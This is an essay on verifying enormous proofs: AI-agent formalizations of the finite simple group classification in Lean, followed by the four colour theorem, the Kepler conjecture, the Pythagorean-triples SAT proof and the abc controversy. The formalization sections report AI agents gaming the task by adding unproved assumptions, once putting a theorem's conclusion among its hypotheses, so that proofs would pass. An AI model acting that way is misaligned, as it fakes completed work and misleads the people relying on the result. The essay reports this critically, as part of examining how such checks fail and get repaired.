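A proof assistant lets mathematicians check a proof without having to trust whoever wrote the other chapters. A team led by Georges Gonthier formalized the Feit–Thompson theorem first, in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq. According to *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (2026), they completed the work in 2012 and described it in 2013. It took fifteen people six years, even with two books that had reorganized the argument. Feit and Thompson's 255 pages are less than 2% of the classification, so at that speed the same team would have needed more than three centuries to formalize all of it. In November 2024, a contributor to the Lean users' forum thought it "hopeless" to ask humans to formalize the whole classification and suggested the problem as a standard challenge for AI (Zulip Chat Archive, 2024).

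*FormaTheoria* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the first large attempt of that kind, which came mainly from Tsinghua University. People gave the AI agents three sources to start from. Whenever a proof needed a result that was not yet in Lean, the agents looked for it in the literature, translated it and proved it, which led them to twelve more books and papers. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) reports that the work ran from January 22 to August 2, 2026, and covered Feit–Thompson and three later theorems in the chain. The code came to more than 994,000 lines, against about 150,000 for the 2012 work with its libraries. The two projects differ in scope, so the ratio is only a rough comparison, but Nie and colleagues concede that building a library quickly does not by itself make it concise.

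The agents found mistakes in standard references. In one definition, both books on Feit–Thompson have the group M where they should have the subgroup H. The agents got stuck there, and a person had to work out what was meant. One lemma holds only if a certain number is odd, a condition its author forgot to state. A well-known German textbook by Bertram Huppert misplaces a factor in Dickson's theorem, which lists the subgroups of PSL₂(q) for every finite number system with q elements, so the printed theorem leaves out a subgroup of 20 elements in PSL₂(25). None of these mistakes threatened Feit–Thompson, and human readers tend to correct such slips without noticing them.

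The agents' own mistakes were more worrying. One agent wrote a theorem into Lean with its conclusion among the assumptions, and Lean accepted the proof because any statement implies itself. The mistake came to light only when the theorem was needed in a later proof, where its assumptions could not be proved. Reviewing the translations separately from the proofs helped a good deal. AI agents reviewing one of the books sent back eleven of fourteen sections on first review.

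### The whole proof in 24 days

Axiom started work on October 1, 2026. Its mathematicians and engineers divided the classification into 108 milestones and about 380 tasks, and dozens of AI agents began claiming tasks the next day. Some agents split theorems into lemmas, while others searched for existing results, wrote Lean proofs, or reviewed statements. An agent that needed an unproved result could pass it to another agent as a new task. The system built on earlier libraries, including about 1.2 million lines from the Tsinghua project, according to 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), an account in the Chinese technology press.

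As at Tsinghua, agents proved what they had been asked to prove by adding assumptions that nobody had established. 机器之心 compares this to showing that a bridge can carry heavy lorries by assuming that its piers are strong enough. Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines that rested on such assumptions. On October 10 the agents had proved that the Monster is simple, but on October 13 they finished only one milestone. They were still writing plenty of correct Lean code, but nobody could tell how much of it helped to prove the final theorem. Axiom then split the remaining problems into smaller tasks and required the agents to explain how the pieces would fit together.

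The formal proof was complete after 24 days. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports that it contains 43.1 million lines and 2.05 million declarations (definitions and theorems) and draws on 715 papers and books. It follows the first-generation proof, so the project checked the argument that mathematicians had been citing since the 1980s. The project credits 31 people, about twice as many as worked on formalizing the Feit–Thompson theorem in the 2000s, which took six years.

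### What the check found

虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) reports that the agents logged hundreds of anomalies in the published papers. Most were typos, wrong table entries or missing conditions. Axiom counts 34 "noteworthy deviations" that it had to resolve, roughly one for every 440 pages. Самойлова's *ИИ-агенты Axiom Math формализовали доказательство самой длинной теоремы в истории математики* (2026) reports that these deviations include statements for which the agents constructed counterexamples.

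One of these was in Aschbacher and Smith's volumes, the 1,221 pages that had closed the quasithin gap. According to one lemma, two quantities are equal, but the agents found a group, SL₂(5), in which one of them is 1 while the equation requires 2. Weakening the equation to an inequality made the lemma true. A later argument had used the equation, however, so the team had to extend an earlier part of the proof to cover the affected cases.

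The most serious problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. For any group G, let O(G) be its largest normal subgroup with an odd number of elements. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) defines G as unbalanced if it contains an involution t, with centralizer C(t), such that O(C(t)) does not lie inside O(G).

The alternating group on seven cards, for example, is unbalanced. One of its elements, t, swaps cards 1 and 2 and also swaps cards 3 and 4. Cycling cards 5, 6 and 7 commutes with t. There are three such moves, counting the one that changes nothing, and they form a normal subgroup of C(t), so O(C(t)) has three elements. But the whole group G is simple and has an even number of elements, so O(G) contains only the move that changes nothing.

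Unbalanced groups make it harder to identify G from the centralizers of its involutions, because such a centralizer can contain a normal subgroup of odd order that doesn't come from O(G). By the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an unbalanced group must contain a component of one of a few known types: a group of Lie type over a finite field of odd order, an alternating group on an odd number of objects, PSL₃(4), or Held's sporadic group. Gilman and Solomon stated the theorem as a conjecture in *Finite Groups with Small Unbalancing 2-Components* (1979) and proved one step toward it.

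In a proof published in 1986, John Walter used a certain family of simple groups. He assumed that when an involution acts on a group in the family, the simple groups among the elements that the involution leaves unchanged also belong to the family.

The agents found that this fails for PSL₂(49). The number system with 49 elements consists of the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers modulo 7 and i² = −1. Replacing i by −i is an involution, just as it is for complex numbers. It doesn't change tables that have no i in them, and those tables form PSL₂(7). The argument was supposed to stay within Walter's family, which contains PSL₂(49) but excludes PSL₂(7) because 7 is a Mersenne prime, one less than a power of 2.

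The counterexample, PSL₂(49), is an ordinary group with 58,800 elements, which is tiny in this subject. The step stood in print for forty years, even though a group theorist could confirm the calculation in minutes once someone had pointed to it.

Axiom could have switched to the second-generation treatment of the theorem, but that would have meant formalizing many new results, so it asked Lyons and Solomon instead. Another route came from a theory Solomon had published in 1976. The agents used it to prove a new result called "Preservation of simple tops", which Axiom combined with known theorems to get the Unbalanced Group Theorem in the form it needed. The argument is in a 35-page paper. According to 机器之心, Axiom's mathematicians noticed after the formalization was finished that first-generation methods gave a shorter route without the new result.

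### A faulty proof of a true theorem

Mathematicians thus relied for four decades on a published proof that contained a false step, although its result was true. Aschbacher had more or less predicted this in 2005, when he wrote that the proof was virtually certain to contain an error somewhere, but that any single error was virtually certain to be easy to correct. He concluded that the theorem was almost certainly right.

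The conclusion was correct, but the reasoning is a little too quick, since small probabilities add up. If a proof has 1,000 errors and each independently has a one in 1,000 chance of being fatal, the chance that at least one is fatal is about 63%. The conclusion therefore depends on how likely each error is to be fatal, and Axiom's count gives some idea of that. All 34 of the noteworthy problems were repairable, but 34 is not a large sample. Even if one error in twelve were fatal, there would be about a 5% chance that none of the 34 were.

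A better explanation for the theorem's survival is probably that the mathematicians who proved it understood the groups in many ways, and did not arrive at the list by following the written proof from beginning to end. When one argument failed, another was usually available, as the two repairs of Walter's step illustrate. A false step is less dangerous in a subject that people understand this well than in a proof that is the only reason to believe its conclusion. Even so, Thompson's missing group shows that leading experts could get the list itself wrong. In that case the theorem as first published was false, and it was lucky that someone noticed while many people were still working on the subject.

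Both problems also lasted for decades. The quasithin gap remained from 1983 to 2004, although specialists knew about it. The error in Walter's proof remained from 1986 to 2026, and there is no sign that anyone knew about it. A method that didn't depend on anyone wanting to read the paper found the error, though more careful reading would presumably have found it eventually.

### What people must still check

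Lean's acceptance of the proof doesn't establish that the formal statement is the classification that group theorists have in mind. The final theorem is that every finite simple group is isomorphic to (has the same structure as) one of the groups on a list that the code constructs, so a person has to check the list.

*Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) gives a human-written statement of the theorem in Lean, without the proof. The statement has four parts, for the cyclic, alternating, Lie-type and sporadic groups. It looks very short, but the words "is sporadic" depend on the definitions of 26 complicated groups. Axiom's version relies on definitions in Tau Ceti, a library that AI contributors write from plans that people draw up and review. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), a post on his blog, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard says that the file with the statement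 imports over 250,000 lines of Tau Ceti, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. He had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully. Axiom describes the review of its own repository as self-assessed.

At 40 lines to a page, 5,600 lines is about 140 pages. A few specialists could read that in weeks, whereas nobody ever read all 15,000 pages of the original. People now have about a hundredth as much to check, and they have to compare definitions with what they know about the groups instead of following an argument.

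Buzzard thinks that by far the strongest evidence for the statement is that Axiom managed to prove it. If a slip in the definitions had turned the Monster into some other group, the real Monster would be missing from the list, and the statement would be false and therefore impossible to prove. This is a good argument, but it doesn't rule out definitions that let in too much, because they make the theorem easier to prove. If the code's notion of a group of Lie type were so loose that it covered every simple group, the theorem would be true but worthless. Reviewers should therefore look hardest for entries on the list that are defined too broadly.

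Lean can help with some of this. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* describes separate constructions of sporadic groups and mentions a public repository with Lean-checked proofs of the size and simplicity of fourteen of them. It also suggests proving that different constructions of the same group are isomorphic. If two teams built the group independently, a Lean-checked proof of this would make an unnoticed mistake in either definition unlikely. A person would still have to read at least one definition and recognize the group.

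## Proofs that rely on computer calculation

The proof that classified the finite simple groups is too long for any one person to read, but all of it was written for human readers. Other proofs depend on computer calculations that no team could repeat by hand. To check one, a referee has to determine whether the program is correct, and ordinary refereeing had no procedure for that.

### Kempe's false proof

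In 1852 Francis Guthrie noticed that four colours were enough to colour a map of the English counties so that no two neighbours matched. He asked whether four colours are enough for every map, if regions that touch only at a point don't count as neighbours. Wilson (2016), in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, describes the long search for a proof. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879.

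Kempe supposed that some map needs five colours and took the smallest such map. Euler's counting formula implies that it contains a country with at most five neighbours. Removing that country leaves a smaller map, which can be coloured with four colours, so the only remaining problem is to find a colour for the removed country.

Suppose the missing country has four neighbours, coloured red, blue, green and yellow in that order around it. The red neighbour forms a chain with all the red and green countries connected to it through other red or green countries. If this chain doesn't reach the green neighbour, swapping red and green along it turns the red neighbour green, so the missing country can be red. If the chain does reach the green neighbour, it cuts the blue neighbour off from the yellow one, and swapping blue and yellow along the blue neighbour's chain makes blue available.

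Two of five neighbours may share a colour, and Kempe used two swaps to remove that colour from both. Each swap works by itself, but the first can change the chain that the second depends on. Percy Heawood pointed this out in 1890, eleven years after Kempe's eight-page paper on this famous problem appeared. Peter Guthrie Tait's proof of 1880 also lasted eleven years before Julius Petersen found a gap in it, as Robin Thomas recounts in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*. So readers were slow to find errors in proofs of this theorem even before the proofs used computers.

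### Appel and Haken's proof

Heawood's objection left most of Kempe's method intact. A group of countries is a reducible configuration if any four-colouring of the rest of the map can be extended to it, perhaps after some swaps, so the smallest map that needs five colours can't contain one. A set of configurations is unavoidable if every map contains at least one of them. An unavoidable set in which every configuration is reducible would therefore prove the theorem. Kempe's set was unavoidable, but one member, the country with five neighbours, was not reducible.

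In 1913 G. D. Birkhoff showed that a diamond of four five-sided countries is reducible. Six countries surround the diamond, and there are 31 essentially different ways to colour them. Sixteen of these colourings extend directly to the diamond, and colour swaps turn the other fifteen into colourings that do.

Proving that a set is unavoidable takes a different argument, which Heinrich Heesch developed. Each country with k sides gets a charge of 6 − k. If three countries meet at every corner, the charges add up to 12. Suppose a map has no country with fewer than five sides, and no pentagon borders another pentagon or a hexagon. Each pentagon then passes a fifth of its charge to each of its five neighbours, which leaves pentagons and hexagons with zero. A seven-sided country starts at −1 and would need six pentagons as neighbours to rise above zero, but then two of those pentagons would border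 each other. Larger countries start too low to become positive. No country ends up with a positive charge, which is impossible because the total is still 12. Every map must therefore contain at least one of the features ruled out at the start.

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, needed a much more elaborate version with 487 rules for moving charge. They worked through about 10,000 neighbourhoods by hand, while a computer tested some 2,000 configurations for reducibility. The largest had a ring of fourteen countries around them, which can be coloured in 199,291 essentially different ways. The tests took about 1,200 hours of computer time. Appel and Haken estimated that a person working full-time would need five years to check the output for one of the harder configurations by hand.

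Mathematicians had reason to be careful about claimed proofs of the four color theorem. In 1971 Yoshio Shimamoto had shown that the theorem would follow if one particular configuration was reducible in a certain sense. Heesch recognized the configuration as one he had already listed as reducible, and word of a proof spread quickly. A 26-hour computer check then showed that it was not reducible in that sense.

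Appel and Haken announced their proof of the four-color theorem in July 1976. Shortly before, Appel's daughter Laurel had checked 700 pages of detailed working and found about 800 mistakes, most of them typing errors. She corrected all but fifty herself, and correcting the rest took five days. Haken took comfort in the proof's "incredible stability", since a bad configuration was easy to replace. The journal's referees were Jean Mayer, who worked through the charge argument with Appel, and Frank Allaire, who had been close to finishing a proof of his own. The paper appeared in December 1977.

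Outsiders had more trouble checking the proof. Ulrich Schmidt spent a year on it for his master's thesis and, according to Thomas, verified about 40% of its first part. He found a mistake that took Haken two weeks to correct, which led to rumours that the proof had collapsed. The mistakes that came to light were in work people had done by hand, although many mathematicians distrusted the computer.

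### Is it a proof?

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko raised the best-known objection in 1979. He argued that mathematicians expect a proof to be surveyable, meaning that a person can go through it and see that the conclusion follows. Nobody can do this with Appel and Haken's proof. A reader has to believe that the program was right and that the machine ran it correctly, and the evidence for that is empirical, as in an experiment. Tymoczko concluded that anyone who accepts the theorem has changed what they mean by a proof. Secco and Pereira (2017) examine how the dispute that followed drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein's distinction between proofs and experiments.

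Ted Swart, a mathematician who had been working on the problem with Allaire, replied that people checking thousands of cases get tired and make mistakes, while "computers do not get tired". The philosopher Paul Teller argued that surveyability matters for checking a proof but isn't part of what makes it a proof. On that view, mathematicians had found a new way to check proofs without changing the meaning of "proof".

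Tymoczko was right that belief in the four-color theorem rested partly on empirical evidence, but so did belief in the classification of finite simple groups, which mathematicians accepted on other people's word. His objection therefore has more to do with a proof's length than with whether a person or a computer carried it out. Swart's reply is also incomplete, because a machine that never tires will still repeat a programmer's mistake every time. Gonthier argues in *Formal Proof* that running the same code again is weak evidence that a result is correct, since programming errors are the most common cause of wrong output.

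Ian Stewart, who writes popular books on mathematics, complained that the proof of the four colour theorem gave no reason why an unavoidable set of reducible configurations should exist, so the answer looked like "a kind of monstrous coincidence". More checking would not have answered this complaint, because it was about understanding why the theorem is true.

### Making the program checkable

Computer scientist John McCarthy's *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986), which survives as a draft, responded to the problem of faulty programs by arguing that the proof should use the computer more. It proposed aiming for a single run of a program, together with a machine-checked proof that the theorem is true if the program outputs yes.

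In 1993 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to read Appel and Haken's 1976 proof and gave up after about a week. Checking it would have meant typing in descriptions of some 1,400 configurations, and they had greater doubts about another part of the proof. It was easier to write a new proof, which took them a year. *The Four-Colour Theorem* (Robertson, Sanders and colleagues, 1997) uses only 633 configurations and 32 rules for moving charge. It also gives the charge argument in a formal notation, so that a person could check it in a few months or a computer in a few minutes.

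Readers still had to trust the programs. In 2000 Georges Gonthier began by using the proof assistant Coq to prove that part of the code for the four color theorem was correct. But he might have misstated what the code was supposed to do, and he decided that the only way to settle this was to formalize the whole theorem.

One of the largest configurations involves about 20 million cases, far too many to write out as separate logical steps. Gonthier instead wrote the reducibility test as a program inside Coq and proved that any configuration it accepts is reducible. Coq could then check each configuration by running the test. The formal proof came to some 60,000 lines. Wilson dates its completion to September 2004, while Gonthier dates it to 2005.

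The work also produced some new mathematics. Gonthier had to replace pictures of maps with exact definitions, and in the process found what he believed was a new way to define when a map can lie flat in the plane. He thinks formal proof may be most valuable for this kind of insight.

### The Kepler conjecture

Johannes Kepler wrote in 1611 that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which people stack cannonballs. That arrangement fills π/√18 of the space, or about 74%. Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998.

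Space has room for infinitely many balls, so the first step is to reduce the problem to one ball and its neighbours. *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) describes a later version of this step. Every ball has radius 1, so any two centres are at least 2 apart. Each neighbour gets a score that falls steadily from 1 to 0 as the distance from its centre to the chosen ball's centre increases from 2 to 2.52. Given some further inequalities, the conjecture follows if the scores around a ball never total more than 12. In the cannonball pyramid, each ball inside touches twelve others, and their scores total exactly 12. At most 15 neighbours need to be considered, which makes this a finite optimization problem.

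If some arrangement scored more than 12, its neighbouring balls would form a network of a restricted kind. One program lists all such networks, 18,762 of them in the later version. A second program shows, for each network, that no actual balls could satisfy all the conditions on distances and angles. A third proves nearly a thousand inequalities used in the argument.

A computer can't test an inequality at every point of a continuous range, so the third program calculates with whole ranges. Suppose it has to show that x − arctan x is positive for every x from 1 to 2. On that range arctan x lies between 0.78 and 1.11, so the difference lies between −0.11 and 1.22. These bounds don't rule out a negative value, so the program splits the range in two. From 1 to 1.5 the difference is at least 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, and from 1.5 to 2 it is at least 1.5 − 1.11 = 0.39. The inequalities in the proof have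 up to six variables and need many more pieces.

The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees. Hales (2024) writes in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that they worked for years until they "became exhausted and quit". Every claim they had checked in detail was essentially correct, and they had become strongly convinced that the approach was sound. Gábor Fejes Tóth, who led the panel, said they were "99% certain". That figure expressed their confidence and was not a measurement, since nobody knew what share of any errors the referees would have found.

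The *Annals* published a shortened version of the proof in 2005. The full version appeared in 2006, nearly eight years after Hales and Ferguson submitted it. The editors also adopted a policy for papers that rely on computer calculation. They might not have the computer part checked line by line, but they would examine how the authors had guarded against errors.

### Flyspeck

Hales had already announced Flyspeck, a project to formalize the proof, in January 2003, partly to bypass the referees. Groups in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi did most of the work and finished in 2014. Hales estimates that the project took about 20 work-years and produced half a million lines. The groups mainly used HOL Light, a proof assistant whose kernel is only a few hundred lines long. HOL Light carries out even simple arithmetic as a series of logical deductions, so checking the inequalities took about 5,000 processor-hours.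 A second run at Radboud University took 9,370 and gave identical results.

The team corrected hundreds of small errors. The most significant was in the main estimate, the most technically difficult part of the original text, and the referees had missed it during years of review. The program that listed the networks also had a bug. It had not affected the original proof, but it caused an early draft of the new version to miss two networks, either of which could in principle have yielded a counterexample. The team fixed all of these problems, and the theorem still held.

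The referees' confidence in the theorem was therefore justified. It is harder to say how well they had checked the proof, because Flyspeck formalized a different one. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) had already changed the text substantially to suit the proof assistants. Hales also adopted a way of dividing up space that Christian Marchal had introduced in 2007, and the final set of inequalities had nothing in common with the original set. Because of these changes, Hales and colleagues say they cannot vouch for the original proof or its code.

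The final statement is short enough for a mathematician to compare with Kepler's claim in a few minutes. For every arrangement of balls, there is a constant c such that, for every r ≥ 1, at most πr³/√18 + cr² centres lie within distance r of a fixed point. Dividing by r³ gives the density, and the term with c becomes negligible as r grows.

The team was less happy with how it had connected two proof assistants. It had classified the networks in Isabelle, then translated the resulting theorem into HOL Light by hand and assumed it there without proof. Hales calls this translation the weakest link in the project.

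### The 200-terabyte proof

A Pythagorean triple consists of three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could determine whether the positive whole numbers can each be coloured red or blue so that no triple has only one colour. In *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (2016), Heule, Kullmann and Marek proved that this is impossible. The numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured this way, but adding 7,825 makes it impossible.

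The certificate for the first half is the colouring itself, which a computer can check in a second. The second half requires ruling out all 2^7825 colourings. Heule and colleagues turned this into a 3-SAT problem. Each number gets a variable that is either red or blue, and each triple gives two rules, that at least one of its numbers is red and that at least one is blue.

Heule and colleagues' software split the problem into a million cases and found a contradiction in each. This took about 35,000 processor-hours, or two days on 800 processors. The software also recorded its reasoning, which filled almost 200 terabytes. They published a 68-gigabyte file that lists how to split up the cases. Anyone can use it to regenerate the full proof in about 13,000 processor-hours and check it in another 16,000.

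Nobody needs to read this proof, because a very simple program can check it. Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp (2016), in *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking*, give a complete checker in 25 lines of the programming language Python, and a small example with three switches, here called x, y and z. There are five rules:

1. x is on or y is on.
2. x is off or y is on.
3. x is on or y is off.
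4. x is off or z is on.
5. y is off or z is off.

The proof that no setting satisfies all five rules has four more lines. Each line adds a new rule and lists the earlier rules that justify it.

6. x is on (from 1 and 3).
7. y is on (from 6 and 2).
8. z is on (from 6 and 4).
9. Contradiction (from 7, 8 and 5).

To check line 6, the program assumes the opposite, that x is off. Rule 1 then forces y to be on, which breaks rule 3. So x must be on, and the program adds this to its list of rules. It checks lines 7 and 8 the same way. At line 9, y and z are both on, which breaks rule 5.

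The checker never has to search, because each line lists the rules to use, in order. The solver may have found these lines by clever guesswork or luck, and its code may be full of bugs, but a false line will fail the check. The proof also marks when a rule is no longer needed, so the checker can delete it and memory doesn't fill up.

Even a short checker could contain a mistake, so Cruz-Filipe and colleagues wrote one in Coq and proved that whenever it accepts a proof, no setting satisfies the rules, even if the proof file contains errors. By October 2016, five months after Heule and colleagues announced their result, this checker had confirmed all million cases. The check used 2,608 days of processor time, nearly twice the 35,000 hours (about 1,460 days) spent finding the proof, but it required no mathematical insight.

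People do understand one part of the result. In every valid colouring up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 have one colour, and 625 and 7,800 have the other. Each pair forms a triple with 7,825, which therefore can't have either colour. But the only known proof that those four numbers must be coloured that way is the computer's enormous search. Heule and colleagues describe such proofs as, from a human point of view, "a giant heap of random information".

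### Delay, cost and what people now trust

| | Four-colour theorem | Kepler conjecture | Pythagorean triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | July 1976 | August 1998 | May 2016 |
| Published in full | after 17 months | after nearly 8 years | the same year |
| Formal proof or proved checker | after about 28 years | after 16 years | after 5 months |
| Main cost of that check | 60,000 lines of Coq | 20 work-years, 500,000 lines | 2,608 processor-days |
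| Errors found | about 800 before publication, few after | hundreds of small ones, one significant | none known |

The difference in delay is due partly to faster computers and partly to how the proofs were written. Appel and Haken's proof and Hales and Ferguson's proof both mixed prose with programs that weren't designed to be checked, so other people, or Hales himself, had to rebuild the arguments before a proof assistant could accept them. Hales found it very unpleasant to verify code that had gone through several translations from an old Java program. Heule and colleagues' solver was set up from the start to produce a proof that a checker could read. Their problem was also unusually well suited to this approach, because expressing it in yes-or-no variables takes almost no mathematical theory.

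In all three cases, people stopped trying to read the whole argument and focused on something much smaller. Gonthier's readers can rely on Coq and a formal definition of a map. Flyspeck's readers can rely on HOL Light's small kernel, and the team also replayed the main part of the proof in a separate system, HOL Zero. For the Pythagorean triples problem, the Coq-verified checker covers everything except the translation of the problem into a logical formula, which Heule and colleagues did with a 19-line program.

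Some mistakes in those 19 lines could still undermine the proof. If the program left out some triples, the theorem would still hold, because a contradiction among fewer rules is also a contradiction among all of them. If it added a rule for three numbers that aren't a triple, the contradiction might depend on that rule and the theorem could be false. A sceptic can check for this by writing a separate program to list the triples and comparing the two lists.

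## Proofs that experts could not settle

The referees of Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture ran out of energy, but they agreed that his approach was sound. By contrast, experts who studied the proof of the abc conjecture that Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University announced in 2012 disagreed for years about whether it was a proof at all. Other important proofs that looked doubtful for a time, including those of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Poincaré conjecture, won general acceptance within a few years.

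### The abc conjecture

If two positive whole numbers a and b have no common factor, their sum c can be compared with d, the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 4 + 11 = 15, those primes are 2, 3, 5 and 11, so d is 330, far larger than c. d is usually larger than c, but 3 + 125 = 128 is an exception. Since 125 is 5³ and 128 is 2⁷, the only primes are 2, 3 and 5, so d is 30 and c is more than four times as large.

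Take positive whole numbers a, b and c with no common factor and a + b = c, and let d be the product of the distinct primes that divide abc. Infinitely many such sums have c larger than d, including 1 + 8 = 9, 1 + 80 = 81 and 1 + 728 = 729. The abc conjecture limits how far c can exceed d. It is the claim that, for every ε > 0, only finitely many triples have c > d^(1+ε) (O'Neil, 2012, *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*). For 3 + 125 = 128, d is 30, so c exceeds d^(1+ε) when ε is 0.1, since 30^1.1 is only about 42, but not when ε is 0.5, since 30^1.5 is about 164.

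David Masser and Joseph Oesterlé proposed the conjecture in 1985. It connects adding with multiplying, and many other results would follow from it. A sharper version, that c is always less than d², would prove Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Suppose xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ, where x, y and z have no common factor. A prime that divides xⁿ also divides x, so d is at most xyz, which is less than z³. Then zⁿ would be less than z⁶, so n could be at most 5, and mathematicians had ruled out 3, 4 and 5 by 1825. The mathematician Dorian Goldfeld called abc "the most important unsolved problem in Diophantine analysis", the study of equations in whole numbers, according to Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026).

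### A theory few people could read

Mochizuki already had a strong reputation in anabelian geometry, which studies how much of a geometric object one can reconstruct from a group of its symmetries. At the end of August 2012 he posted four papers totaling 500 pages on his website, as Lo reported in *Mathematician claims to have proved the 'abc conjecture'*.

The papers develop what Mochizuki calls inter-universal Teichmüller theory, or IUT. Readers had to learn about Frobenioids, Hodge theatres and the log-theta-lattice before they could understand the theorems. The theory also builds on seventeen papers published between 1995 and 2015, which Mochizuki (2026) lists in *On the Formalization of IUT*. He describes the result as a vicious cycle in which people won't study the papers seriously without some confidence that the theory is correct, but can't gain that confidence without studying them.

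Mochizuki made this worse by declining invitations to lecture abroad. In November 2012 the mathematician and blogger O'Neil argued that Mochizuki had not yet proved anything, because a proof has to convince other mathematicians and it is the author's job to do so. In 2015 many arithmetic geometers (who study whole-number equations through geometry) met in Oxford to work through the earlier papers and present them to one another. Kiran Kedlaya describes the workshop in the ZEN Mathematics Center's *For the LANA Project Announcement* (2026). He found it enlightening, but it did not lead to a breakthrough.

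Even the main result was hard to state precisely. In *The Statement of Mochizuki's Corollary 3.12* (2020), Dupuy and Hilado worked out the theory's starting data for a single elliptic curve (a type of cubic equation). They had planned one paper on what the corollary says but split it in two.

### The step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12

Most of the dispute has been about one step in the third paper, where Mochizuki derives Corollary 3.12 from Theorem 3.11. His 2026 progress report gives a simplified picture of what this step has to achieve.

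Raising numbers to a power preserves multiplication but not addition. For instance, (2 × 3)² equals 2² × 3², but (2 + 3)² is 25 while 2² + 3² is 13. Mochizuki takes two copies of a number system and links each number x in one copy to its N-th power in the other. The link preserves multiplication and certain symmetry groups. He says an algorithm starting from only what the link preserves can describe parts of both copies inside one common container, with a limited error.

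The height of a whole number x is the logarithm of its size, so the link multiplies heights by N. If the container also shows that the height h hardly changes, then Nh is at most h plus some fixed error. If N is 5 and the error is 20, then 5h is at most h + 20, so h is at most 5. In the real theory, h is the height of an elliptic curve built from a, b and c, and a suitable bound on h implies the abc conjecture. Theorem 3.11 describes the container, and Corollary 3.12 makes the comparison.

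In March 2018 Peter Scholze of Bonn, who received the Fields Medal later that year, and Jakob Stix of Frankfurt spent a week in Kyoto discussing this with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. Scholze and Stix concluded in a ten-page report that there was no proof. In the simplified picture, each copy of the number system has its own number line for measuring heights, and Mochizuki keeps the lines apart by labelling them. Scholze and Stix objected that comparing two heights eventually requires placing them on the same line. If this is done consistently, a height of 100 on one side of the link is 500 on the other, so the error has to be at least 400. For a height of 1,000 it has to be at least 4,000. Because the error grows along with h, the inequality puts no limit on h.

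Mochizuki replied that Scholze and Stix had refuted a simplified theory of their own. He argues that the copies must stay distinct in IUT, and that identifying them removes what makes the algorithm work. In *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)*, Mochizuki (2025) adds that their ten-page manuscript contains no proof that the simplified theory bears on the original, only a statement that they are confident the missing details would not matter. He also says that they have not published it in a journal and have turned down many offers to discuss the matter further.

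This is a fair criticism of the ten pages. Kedlaya, who has no stake in the theory, likewise came to think that the apparent contradiction came from a miscommunication. But removing an objection doesn't prove the conjecture. If the comparison works because the copies are kept distinct, Mochizuki should be able to show other specialists exactly where the argument uses that distinction, and most of those who tried to follow him could not see it. *The ABC Conjecture Has Probably Not Been Proven* (2025) reports that James Douglas Boyd interviewed Mochizuki and his colleagues at length, then wrote a summary that sided with Scholze and Stix on the main point. Mochizuki called Boyd's article amateur journalism.

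### Published but not accepted

The four papers appeared in March 2021 in *Publications of the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences*, a journal run by Mochizuki's own institute. He was its editor-in-chief but took no part in the decision, which the journal gave to a separate committee. Refereeing had taken more than seven years, but referees' reports are confidential, so sceptics could not find out why the referees had accepted the argument for Corollary 3.12. Scholze reviewed the published papers for the database zbMATH that year and wrote that the argument was still not a proof.

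Mochizuki points out that IUT now consists of five papers in two refereed journals, and says that mathematicians have verified it "countless times". Refereeing normally works because readers trust the journal to choose a competent and independent referee. Here the journal's independence was in question, and well-known specialists had already said publicly which step they thought failed, so the journal's acceptance could not resolve their objection.

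Kirti Joshi of the University of Arizona took a third position. In preprints posted from 2021, he agreed with the critics that Mochizuki had not shown that the copies of the number system really differ. Joshi tried to construct different copies with tools from p-adic Hodge theory, a neighbouring field, and in 2024 he claimed a proof of abc on that basis. Neither side accepted it. Scholze said that the argument did not work, and Mochizuki compared the preprints to the hallucinations of ChatGPT. In his 2025 report, Mochizuki also objects that Joshi has published no research in either of the two relevant fields, which is a reason to read the preprints carefully but does not show a mistake in them.

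Prize money did not help much either. In 2023 supporters of IUT in Japan announced a yearly prize of $20,000 to $100,000 for the best paper with important new developments in the theory, according to ZEN University's *Establishment of International Award for IUT Theory and First IUGC Conference* (2023). They also offered a million dollars to the first person to publish a paper showing an inherent flaw in the theory. The dispute has also hurt people who have little to do with abc. Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie* describes mathematicians trying to free anabelian geometry from its association with the dispute.

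### How Wiles's and Perelman's proofs were settled

Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had a gap, but nobody argued for years about whether it was there. After his lectures in June 1993, the editor Barry Mazur divided the 200-page manuscript among six referees, one for each chapter. Nick Katz spent the summer on his chapter and e-mailed Wiles whenever he didn't understand something. Wiles could usually answer within a day or so, but in late August he could not. The proof needed an upper limit on the size of a certain group, and his method did not give one in every case.

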